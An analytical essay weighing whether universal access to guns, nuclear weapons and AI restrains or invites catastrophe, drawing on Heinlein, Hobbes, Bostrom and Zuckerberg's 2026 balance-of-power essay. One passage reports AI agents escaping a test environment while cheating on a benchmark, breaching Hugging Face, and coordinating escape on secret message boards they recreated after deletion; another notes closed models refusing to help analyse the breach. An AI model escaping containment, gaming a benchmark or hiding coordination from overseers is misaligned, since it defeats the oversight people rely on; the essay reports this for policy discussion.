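# Does universal access to powerful capabilities stabilize or destabilize a society?

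## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Students of weapons, crime and government have long disagreed about whether a society becomes safer or more dangerous when nearly everyone can use a powerful capability. One answer is the slogan "an armed society is a polite society". It comes from a character in *Beyond This Horizon*, by the American science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, which was serialised in a magazine in 1942 and published as a book in 1948. Men in the novel carry guns and settle insults by duel, and the character reasons that people mind their manners when rudeness could get them killed. He then praises gunfighting for killing off "the weak and the stupid", a remark the slogan omits. American gun-rights advocates later took up the sentence, and Barry Popik's *An armed society is a polite society*, a history of the phrase, has examples from 1975 onwards. In August 2026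 Mark Zuckerberg applied a version of the claim to artificial intelligence in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*.

Opponents reply that if everybody has the capability, somebody will use it to do great harm. A third group thinks the answer varies by capability and depends mostly on whether defences spread as fast as the means of attack.

### Three mechanisms

The claim that wide access keeps people in check runs together three mechanisms, which can succeed or fail separately.

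The mechanism Heinlein had in mind is fear of retaliation. For example, a host and a guest who can each review the other publicly both have a reason to behave well, and if the threat works, neither posts a bad review. For it to work, the injured party must know who harmed them and be able to retaliate, and the offender must have something to lose.

A different idea is that a well-meaning majority outmatches a harmful minority. When a vandal defaces a page of an online encyclopedia, any of thousands of readers can restore it with a click. This works even though the vandal may be anonymous and unafraid, because repair takes about as little effort as damage and far more people want to repair. In 2015, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, whether freely available AI would empower "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional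 bad actor. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes the exchange to dispute it. The slogan that it takes a good guy with a gun to stop a bad one also describes a fight that the right side wins, unlike Heinlein's line, which is about preventing the fight.

The remaining mechanism is a check by citizens on their rulers. A police officer who knows that any bystander can film an arrest has a reason to follow the rules, and would have less reason if only the police had cameras. This mechanism depends on the gap in capability between the many and the few who govern them, so it would still work if neighbours went on treating each other as badly as before. It fails if citizens cannot act together, or if the government has so much more of the same capability that theirs has little effect.

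### Access, ownership and possession

Universal access means that nearly anyone who wants a capability can use it, whether or not they own or control it. Ownership is narrower than access. *Bivalent impact of social networks on overarming* (Fu, Herron and Rockmore, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 30 per cent of American adults owned a gun and 42 per cent lived in a household with one. Neither figure includes teenagers who know where the key to the gun cabinet is, although they also have access.

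Having a copy of a piece of software and being able to use it can be entirely separate. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of an AI model from practical access to it, which depends on cost, ease of use and fitness for the task. In early 2025 anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight specialised chips, costing around $200,000 in total. Nobody outside OpenAI could download GPT-4, yet people could use it through OpenAI's service with an ordinary computer. When a model is offered as a service, its owner can watch how people use it and cut them off. This helps against criminals but weakens the check on rulers, because citizens who depend on a company's permission can lose the tool just when they need it against the company, or against a government that pressures the company.

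Universal access, possession by a few rivals and possession by one are different situations. Only nine states have nuclear weapons now, and from 1945 to 1949 only the United States had them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the fear that a single country might be the only one with powerful AI and gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely.

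People who argue against a monopoly often go from "more than one" to "everyone". Alexander's essay illustrates this with a story set in the 1920s. Well-meaning people fear that the first nuclear power will rule the world, so when they discover a bomb that anyone can build from the engine of a Model T Ford, they mail the instructions to every household. A botched build usually destroys a hemisphere, and both hemispheres are gone within a week. The story is set up to favor its conclusion, since carelessness alone is enough to end the world in it. But it does show that an argument against one owner doesn't by itself justify access for billions of users, because there are options in between.

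### What counts as stability

Stability here covers the level of everyday harm, the chance of a catastrophe, and the chance that one group comes to dominate the rest. A single change can improve one of these and worsen another, as in the stability-instability paradox described by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Two states that can destroy each other have a strong reason to avoid all-out war. Each may then feel freer to start a small war, trusting that the other will not dare let it grow, so the harm from small wars can rise even as the chance of catastrophe falls. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* uses the paradox as part of a framework for studying NATO.

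Much of the disagreement over universal access is between people concerned with different outcomes. Gun-rights advocates mostly talk about robbery and assault, people worried about engineered diseases talk about catastrophe, and defenders of freely downloadable AI talk about domination. Each group could be right about its own outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, and that the consequences depend on accountability and on who can contest a decision.

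### Punishment, denial and the size of the harm

Deterring people means getting them not to do something they might otherwise want to do. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a study of how states prevent attacks by other states, describes the two classic ways to do this. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would hurt the attacker more than even a successful attack would help. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of a parked car, where a theft-prevention device or just an empty back seat sends the thief to an easier target. Some of the classic theorists whom Mazarr and colleagues review thought denial was more persuasive, because an attacker can see a defence but has to guess whether the victim will carry out a threat.

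Punishment depends on attribution, which means identifying the attacker confidently enough to respond. A prison sentence doesn't deter a thief who is sure he won't be identified, but a lock still stops him. So fear of retaliation, the mechanism in Heinlein's line, weakens wherever people can act anonymously. The well-meaning majority counters attacks mostly by blocking them and repairing the damage, which doesn't require knowing who the attacker is.

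Whether denial is practical depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or repair the damage. The idea comes from military studies, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes it in terms of the investment each side needs to win. A brick costs next to nothing and a shop window costs hundreds of pounds, which favours the attacker. A second login step favours the defender, because it takes the owner of an email account a few seconds and stops many thieves who have stolen the password. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than a hundred experts, harms become less likely and less severe as the balance moves towards defence, and more likely or more damaging as it moves towards offence. The balance can differ between two uses of the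 same tool, so asking whether "technology" favours attack or defence is not very useful.

The last distinction is between cumulative and single-event harm. Cumulative harm consists of many separate incidents, as with car theft, and halving the incidents roughly halves the harm. Single-event harm is so large that one successful attack decides the outcome. Suppose that 5,000 people each independently attempt such an attack, with one chance in a thousand of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Deterring half of them lowers that chance only to about 92 per cent. If there were only a handful of attempts, halving them would nearly halve the danger, so the benefit of deterrence depends heavily on how many people would try.

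Single-event harm is also hard to learn about from experience. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of twenty years without one is about 82 per cent, so twenty quiet years hardly distinguish that world from a perfectly safe one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) applies this point to open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It concludes that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence that they are safe. That is a little too strong, because quiet years are evidence against the highest estimates of the danger, even though they can't rule out a small yearly risk.

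### What each body of evidence can test

Guns offer the most data. Millions of people own them, shootings are common, and American states have changed their laws at different times, which lets researchers compare places and years. This evidence bears on everyday harm and on fear of retaliation between individuals, but a study can easily test something other than the claim. The Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *Road Rage* summarises a 2004 national survey of more than 2,400 drivers, in which the researchers asked whether an armed society is a polite one. Seventeen per cent admitted to rude gestures in the past year and 9 per cent to aggressive tailgating, and both were more common among people who had been in a vehicle with a gun in it. These results seem to contradict the slogan, but bad-tempered people may be more likely to carry guns. Heinlein's claim was also about how everyone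 behaves when anyone might be armed, and comparing armed with unarmed drivers does not test that.

People may choose to arm themselves even when this leaves society worse off, so their choice does not help test the claim. Fu and colleagues built a mathematical model in which pairs of people, armed or unarmed, sometimes come into confrontation. Having the only gun is an advantage, and facing a gun without one is a disadvantage. Two armed people risk a shoot-out, the worst outcome in the model for both. Individuals start to buy guns once the chance of a confrontation exceeds the net cost of owning a gun, divided by the sum of the cost of an unarmed quarrel and the cost of being unarmed against a gun. With the paper's illustrative numbers, this threshold is about 7 per cent, but some gun ownership lowers society's total cost only when the chance of confrontation passes 25 per cent. Between those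 two thresholds, individuals have reason to buy guns even though their purchases raise the total cost.

Someone who believes the polite-society slogan could fairly object that the model treats the chance of confrontation as fixed, when guns are supposed to lower it. Testing the slogan therefore requires measuring whether people provoke each other less as more of them are armed, and whether the drop is large enough to offset the quarrels that become deadlier.

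A person with a pistol can usually harm only people nearby, often in front of witnesses, and even a massacre ends. We therefore can't infer from the crime figures what happens when one user can harm millions of people from another continent.

Nuclear weapons do have that scale, and they provide the main evidence on whether fear of retaliation can prevent single-event harm. But they belong to states, which have territory to hit and leaders who generally want to survive, and which are few enough to watch one another closely. David Wroe, a former national security correspondent, argues in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that strategists spent whole careers keeping the peace between what were largely two players, while universal access to advanced AI would mean 8.3 billion. The nuclear record is evidence only about possession by a few rivals, because universal access to these weapons has never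 existed.

Cyberattacks come closer to that because attack software costs almost nothing to copy, its users can strike from anywhere, and identifying them is often slow or uncertain. They are good evidence of what happens when punishment is weak and there are many defenders. Most of the harm so far has been cumulative, and victims can usually restore their systems, so finding that a society can tolerate cyberattacks would not show that it could tolerate attacks whose damage it cannot undo. Biological weapons are a better guide to irreversible harm, particularly by people who do not fear retaliation. But few people have tried to use them, and an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill that no one can send over the internet. Judging the harms of restricting access requires evidence about concentrated power, which comes from the history of governments and monopolies.

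AI resembles each of these in some ways but matches none of them. Like other software, it can spread by copying. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, and they spread irreversibly once released. Unlike a warhead, AI is also a general tool that people use to write letters and look for new drugs. Its hostile uses are hard to separate from its protective ones. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which an AI system probes a computer network for weaknesses that its owner can fix or an intruder can exploit. A society that restricts AI therefore gives up benefits, some of them defensive, that it would not lose by restricting warheads. If it leaves AI unrestricted, it has to pick out the dangerous uses from an enormous volume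 of ordinary ones.

AI also changes faster than the weapons people compare it with. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that progress in chips and algorithms would probably make any system of deterrence between AI powers temporary. The same progress could upset a balance among ordinary users within a year or two after it forms.

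## The case that wide access restrains abuse

### Early versions

The founders of OpenAI thought ordinary users with access to AI would keep one another in check. They announced the organisation as a non-profit in December 2015, and its co-chairs, Altman and Elon Musk, explained the plan to the journalist Steven Levy in the online magazine Backchannel. Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and better still if each was an extension of an individual's will. Altman promised that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Levy pointed out that a "Dr. Evil" would get it too.

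In the answer that Alexander quotes, Altman also made a second argument, besides his appeal to the good majority. If a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else malfunctions or falls into malicious hands, nothing can counteract it. This argument claims only that a world with many AIs is safer than a world with one, not that it is safe. Later advocates move between the two arguments, and the second is much easier to defend.

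OpenAI's founders soon qualified the promise of openness. In a 2016 email quoted by Fortune (2024), co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the result, but that OpenAI did not need to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup." This change matters to the argument that wide access restrains abuse, because people who receive only the benefits of an AI cannot use it against someone who abuses the technology.

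Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes this case in reply to a proposal that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their developers. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a filtered service. The company's insiders would still have the full model, which they could study, retrain and use to build its successor. Others who want power would get a copy through bribery or theft, or train their own model, which Howard thought cost about $100 million. The restriction would then mainly constrain the people who obey it, which is also a standard argument against gun control.

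Howard compared full access to AI with education and the vote, which elites once thought too dangerous for ordinary people. Most people are not "Bad Guys", he wrote, and society would be safer if its experts on computer security and bioweapons could all work with the best models. He still wanted rules for high-risk uses, and he preferred securing dangerous equipment, such as benchtop DNA printers, to policing every computer. He thought there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1 per cent. Three years later, advocates of wide access themselves expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a few years, so they can no longer count on society having decades to adjust.

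Dylan Dean's article *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* (September 2023) compares AI to firearms. Dean accepts that nuclear weapons are safest with a few rational governments, because nobody can disable the enemy's missiles in time and both sides lose. (The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that their spread to more states could help keep the peace.) With guns, another armed person can stop a shooter partway. Dean thinks guns lead to tyranny if only the state has them and to plunder if only criminals do, so a free society should spread them widely. He puts AI in the same class as guns because unequal intelligence lets one person exploit another, which is also why defendants get lawyers.

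That comparison supports the claim that unequal intelligence is dangerous, but it does not show that one AI can interrupt an attack made with another. Dean distinguishes guns from nuclear weapons by whether a defender with the same weapon can interrupt an attack. If some uses of AI leave no time for a defence, his reasoning would favour restricting those uses to a few people.

### Balance of power as the foundation of safety

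In the summer of 2026, Meta, one of the largest AI companies, made this argument its stated policy. Zuckerberg (2026) proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July. Meta's much longer essay followed on 10 August.

Zuckerberg argues that people want incompatible things, so any single AI system would have to favour some people over others. He therefore rejects what he describes as the conventional view, that developers who take enough time can solve alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals people intend for it) and so produce a single benevolent superintelligence. In his view, safety has to come from making sure that nobody's AI prevails, much as a constitution divides power among officials.

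Zuckerberg's main example is a lawsuit in which only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and so could win even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he writes, courts would be fairer than they are today, when the richer side can often hire better lawyers.

The example depends on the court as well as the lawyers. Neither side controls the judge, each gets to answer the other, and an appeal can undo a mistake. A cyberattack or a poisoning has no such procedure. The attacker picks the moment, and the victim may not know they are under attack. Even in court, universal access may not make the two sides equally strong. Meta plans free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power, so a rich litigant could still have the stronger lawyer, though perhaps with a smaller advantage than now.

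In a second thought experiment, one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost any system. If everyone has that skill, Zuckerberg argues, they will use it to find and repair the flaws. He expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. This is deterrence by denial, which works without retaliation but requires the owners of hospitals, water plants and old office computers to install the repairs before somebody exploits the flaws.

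For criminals and terrorists, Zuckerberg relies on a different principle, that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". He points out that police and armed forces already have more weapons and intelligence than the people they pursue, and says that with AI they will also have more computing power and sometimes better models. In 2024, TIME similarly quoted him as expecting institutions with more computing power to check bad actors with less. In the same article, Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected that not all large actors are benevolent and that AI-powered attacks are a far greater threat to countries with new institutions and few resources.

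A government strong enough to stop every criminal is also stronger than every citizen, which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's wish, elsewhere in the essay, for the balance of power to favour individuals. Part of his solution is a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people do with their AI agents, the programs that act on their behalf. But he also wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, which a company can't do for activity it can't see.

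Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical weapons differently from cyber threats. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that his July article proposed broad access as the remedy for cyber threats but coordination between governments and other institutions for biological ones. In the August essay, he added that AI companies should keep reducing these risks in their models, governments should control the production and distribution of harmful materials, and regulators should approve new treatments faster. He thinks physical materials will be easier to control than knowledge.

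None of these measures relies on each person's neighbours having equal tools. The exception is partial, because Zuckerberg still holds that faster science is the long-term answer. He also says that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That is sensible for cumulative harm but a poor plan for single-event harm, because the first example may be catastrophic.

### The open-weights letter

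A group of companies had already made a narrower case on 24 July in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. The 25 original signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had joined, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The later list includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

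Much of the letter is about competition and cost, but it also makes a safety argument. The signatories concede that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models to detect and rehearse attacks. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and each becomes a single point of failure if society relies on a handful of them. Many independent researchers can examine an open model and repair its weaknesses.

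This argument does not depend on fear of retaliation. The admission about tracing would count against a argument based on that fear, since punishing someone requires knowing who was responsible. The letter also objects to relying *solely* on closed models, which supports having some capable open models but does not settle whether models with the most dangerous capabilities should be open.

Both sides have commercial interests. As Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* explains, Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to models that only they control.

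Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to ban open weights and asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Next Web describes Anthropic's alternative as giving vetted organisations early use of its cyber models without handing over the weights. Vetting gets powerful tools to some defenders without making them available to everyone, but whoever chooses the organisations has to guess which ones will need the tools.

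### The argument in five premises

These versions differ in emphasis, but they can all be put in the same form.

1. The people who would use the capability to do serious harm are few.
2. Everyone else has tools at least as good as theirs.
3. Those tools can block the harmful few, or identify and punish them.
4. The response comes before the harm is irreversible.
5. The alternative to wide access is concentration of power, which is worse.

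The first four claims are supposed to show that wide access restrains abuse, but they only do so together. For example, a million well-equipped defenders are no help if they act too late. The fifth claim compares wide access with the alternatives, as Altman did in 2015. If it is true, wide access could be the better choice even if the other four hold only some of the time.

Ordinary life supports the first premise, since most people who own a car never drive it into a crowd. But a small share of the world's population can still be a lot of people. If one person in a million wanted to cause a catastrophe, that would be 8,300 people out of 8.3 billion. Zuckerberg's evidence is that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem. He suggests that, unlike cyberattacks, attacks with these compounds offer little financial reward. If that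 is why they have been rare, they should stay rare under wide access. But if would-be poisoners mostly lacked the skill, an AI that supplies it would remove what held them back. We can't tell from the record alone which explanation is right, though we might from studies of who tried and why they failed.

The second premise is doubtful if "tools" includes the computers that run the models. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, points out that five companies, including Meta, own two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. When everyone has the same model, whoever can run more copies of it for longer has the advantage. This may help against a lone criminal with a laptop, but it hurts citizens who hope to check a government or a large company, and a small clinic facing a well-funded gang.

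For the third premise, advocates cite open-source software, which Zuckerberg says has proved more secure because more people can find its flaws. They can also point to a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and, while trying to cheat on a benchmark, got into Hugging Face's systems through a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the logs of the attack, but commercial closed models refused on security grounds, Axios reports, so it used open models that it could run itself. This is good evidence that safeguards against attackers can also obstruct defenders. However, Hugging Face used the open models after the breach, so the case shows that open tools help with investigation and repair but is little evidence that they help with prevention. It is also no evidence that they help with punishment, because the attacker was software. The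 records of firearms and cyberattacks provide broader evidence on this premise.

Biology is the hardest case for timing. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Amodei worries that capable models could quickly help turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. He says testing before release should settle the matter. For software, the delay can be much shorter, and victims can often restore what they lost. The fourth premise can therefore hold for some uses of a model but not others.

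The last premise can be tested against the history of governments and monopolies. It also depends on what the alternative to wide access is, which critics dispute.

### Three criticisms and the replies to them

Wroe's main objection, in the July article at Open Forum, is that nobody has shown why 8.3 billion players should settle into a stable balance when this was hard enough for two. An advocate can answer that the Cold War is a poor comparison. Nuclear strategists worried about two rivals with no police force above them. Most of the 8.3 billion would not threaten one another, and each extra player is far more likely to be a defender than an attacker. Societies already live with billions of people who could poison a neighbour's food. This is a fair answer to the point about numbers, but it assumes that no single player can do unlimited damage, so it holds only where the fourth premise does.

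Wroe also warns that even if a balance comes eventually, a period of "cyber and other security carnage" might come first and do permanent damage. To reduce this risk, Zuckerberg proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, and send engineers to help, so that it can repair critical systems before the public release. That would help, but it temporarily restricts access by giving the models to some defenders first. Zuckerberg also says that delaying American releases by even a month could make the country lose its lead, but a month may be too short for a water company that takes a year to replace its software.

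Zuckerberg can consistently make an exception for biology, because a death can't be reversed the way a computer can be restored from a backup. Wroe sees the exception as an admission that the whole strategy is unreliable, but that doesn't follow. It does mean that Zuckerberg has to argue for balance of power one capability at a time, rather than appeal to it as a general principle.

On the fifth premise, Wroe says the choice between access for all and control by a few is false, because elected governments could regulate everybody's access, including their own. Howard answered this in 2023 by arguing that a licensing board that decides who may build the most powerful technology might become the most powerful body in the world, and that the companies it regulates would try to capture it. This is a real danger in one kind of regulation, but Howard's argument has less force against rules that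 require safety tests without choosing who may build.

In *Superintelligence is a dragon*, an August 2026 column in Platformer, the technology journalist Casey Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Newton thinks Zuckerberg has redefined safety as a matter of who has AI, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control it. He cites the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, which had coordinated their escape on secret message boards and recreated the boards after OpenAI deleted them. Wider access to a system doesn't give people more power if the system doesn't reliably obey them.

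Zuckerberg replies that uncontrolled AI is most dangerous when nothing else can match it. He wants several companies to build many agents with different goals that check one another, and he thinks the worst case is a company that keeps its strongest models to itself. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him, since it came from inside a closed company and the victim responded by turning to open models. But the agents in that attack helped each other. Many AIs can check one another only if they don't share the same faults or find it useful to cooperate, and millions of copies of one popular model might do both.

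Zuckerberg also concedes that self-improving AI could break the balance. A system that learned to get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt could outmatch everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that several companies reach this stage at about the same time and reserve most of their computing power for people's own goals. Reaching it together would depend partly on luck. Reserving the computing power would require fierce competitors to divert it from work that would help them win, although Zuckerberg hopes they can build enough for both.

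Yank-Jacobs's November 2026 essay also discusses competition. By September, Altman and Musk, who had made the case for widespread AI in 2015, had joined Amodei in calling for "pacing" its development. Zuckerberg had not, and argued that markets already give companies enough reason to keep their products under control. Yank-Jacobs fears that a capable rival that puts speed ahead of safeguards will force more careful companies to do the same or fall behind. He also objects to Zuckerberg's plan to deliver superintelligence to everyone, which he calls a "war of all against all", because it would put something like a "machine god" in the pockets of good and evil people alike.

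Part of his case is about Zuckerberg's record and motives, and one can accept that part without rejecting the argument for wide access. Mike Masnick (2026) does so in *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI*, where he shares Zuckerberg's worry about centralisation but calls him the last person anyone should trust to fix it. Zuckerberg gives the better reply to the point about competition in his August essay, where he argues that people won't hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so a careless company will lose customers. That is plausible for an agent that leaks its owner's medical records or empties the wrong bank account, but much less so for one that helps its owner attack someone else, because the customer is not the victim and has no complaint.

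## The case that wide access makes catastrophe likely

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes expected people of equal power to attack one another, whereas advocates of wide access expect them to restrain one another. He thought differences in strength hardly matter, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. When two people of equal ability want the same thing, both think they can get it. Someone who plants a good field should therefore expect others to take it, and whoever takes it is in the same danger from the next group.

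Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake, and their peaceful neighbours can't survive for long by defence alone. Hobbes concluded that the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", which means overpowering anyone who might be a threat before they overpower you. A society could fall into such pre-emptive attacks even if most of its members only wanted to be left alone.

Hobbes also disagreed with the idea behind the polite-society slogan, almost three centuries before it was written. He wrote that where no authority keeps people in awe, they fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion", because punishing one insult discourages others. Heinlein's character expected fear of death to stop the insults. Hobbes put fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace, but thought it worked by persuading them to set up a common power over everyone.

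Hobbes relied mostly on everyday evidence, such as people locking their doors and traveling armed even in countries with laws and officers to enforce them. He admitted that the war of all against all had probably never existed across the whole world. He also noticed that kings stand permanently armed against each other while their subjects go on working and trading. Because modern societies have police and courts, his argument applies to them only if everyone gains a power that the police can't contain.

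### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example changes one fact about physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a bomb needs only a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object, arranged correctly. In this scenario, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the American government closes the physics departments, the expelled students try to guess the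 reason, and some guess correctly. Scientists abroad make the discovery anyway.

After a few cities are destroyed, governments try to confiscate glass and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance, and the authorities may execute on the spot anyone who has the banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one. We escaped this because uranium happens to be hard to enrich.

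According to the hypothesis itself, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

- Limited preventive policing: states can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
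- Limited global governance: the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are involved.
- Diverse motivations: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

All three describe the world as it is now. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

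A black ball could take several forms, including a technology that gives powerful states a reason to strike first. Universal access matters most to what Bostrom calls a type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend a year making a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

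Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. Its members might act out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen. Some people with these motives would give up if they expected to be caught, but by definition the residual would not. He therefore thinks deterrence is inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies, even if the police caught every culprit. He thinks only surveillance close enough to stop people during their preparations would work in general. He calls the hypothesis an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

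### Attackers and careless users

The legal writer Benjamin Wittes had already imagined a member of this residual in *Innovation's Darker Future* (2010). In his scenario, set in 2025, a molecular biology graduate student secretly recreates smallpox with equipment bought online and alters it to infect even vaccinated people. Nobody at the student's laboratory notices, because such work has become routine. Wittes called the tools that make this possible "technologies of mass empowerment".

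Wittes and the law professor Gabriella Blum later extended his argument to drones, robots and computer networks. In *The Future of Violence* (2015), they argue that the power to hurt large groups no longer belongs only to states, and that governments which can't protect their citizens will lose their legitimacy. Hobbes also justified government by the protection it provides. An essay adapted from the book begins with a spider in the shower that might be a tiny surveillance drone sent by a neighbour, and a victim who can't tell whether anything has happened can't retaliate.

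If everyone has a new power, somebody will almost certainly use it for evil. The same is true of kitchen knives, which societies tolerate. The argument for restriction therefore depends on how much harm one user can do, as well as on whether a bad user exists.

Catastrophe doesn't require a malicious user, either. In his 2015 reply to OpenAI's founders, Alexander thought that "Dr. Evil" was the wrong person to worry about. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI system until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good's best hope is a head start, which she might get if the most talented researchers join her and keep their results secret. If she publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the system on while she is still testing, so the most careless person in the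 world sets the pace for everyone. The builders of his Model T bomb are careless in the same way, and none of them intends to blow up a hemisphere.

Alexander said he was assuming that AI might jump very quickly from below human ability to far above it, and that very capable AI would be hard to control. He accepted that openness makes more sense if progress is slow and AI is easy to control. His example of a jump was an AI that went from being as clever as a cow to building a ring around the sun in a month. AI has since improved a great deal, but over years, and with several companies at similar levels. That weakens his case for the first assumption. But carelessness is still dangerous without a one-month jump if many people can run a system without testing it and one of its mistakes might be irreversible.

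Punishment is even less useful against accidents than against fanatics, because accidents aren't deliberate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) describes a world of ten billion people in which only 500 have a button that would destroy everything. If each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance of civilisation collapsing within the decade is 99 per cent. Bostrom describes a related danger among well-meaning people who share the same goals. If each can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous design, the one who most underestimates the risk is likely to go ahead. With enough people, someone will underestimate the risk enough to act, even if nearly all of them judge it well.

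### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose N people have a capability and each independently attacks with probability p. The chance that nobody attacks is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million and N is one million, this is about 63 per cent.

If eight billion people have the capability and the chance that any one of them attacks remains one in a million, we should expect about 8,000 attacks. If fear of punishment stopped 99 per cent of the attackers, which is far better than any criminal justice system manages, we should still expect about 80 attacks, and the chance of having none would be effectively zero.

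If the attacks were burglaries, cutting them from 8,000 to 80 would be a great success, because 7,920 households would keep their belongings. But if any one attack could end civilisation, the policy would have failed completely, because the first of the remaining 80 would do all the damage that the 8,000 could have done. To reduce the chance of catastrophe to 1 per cent, deterrence would have to stop all but about one in 800,000 attackers.

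These figures assume that every attack succeeds. Suppose instead that defences defeat all but one in a thousand. Without deterrence, 8,000 attempts would produce about eight catastrophes. With deterrence, 80 attempts would produce an expected 0.08, which means about an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophe. A 99 per cent cut in attempts would therefore not prevent catastrophe on its own, but combined with these defences it probably would. The expected number of successes is the number of people, times the chance that each attacks, times the chance that an attack succeeds. Deterrence makes a real difference only when it brings this number to around one or below.

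The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts. E is the number of people, groups or states that could end it, and P is the yearly chance that each one does. The chance of collapse reaches one half after roughly 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos put E at about 2 today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far E might rise, he counted the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, and found about 180,000 with five papers or more.

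If a discovery let 10,000 people end civilisation, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of doing it, the risk would reach 1 per cent in ten years and 50 per cent in about 700. With a million such people, it would reach 50 per cent in seven years. The estimate of how many people could do it comes from a count of published authors, though some published under more than one name and most could not engineer a dangerous organism today. The annual chance per person is a guess. If it is a hundred times too high, the predicted survival time is a hundred times too short.

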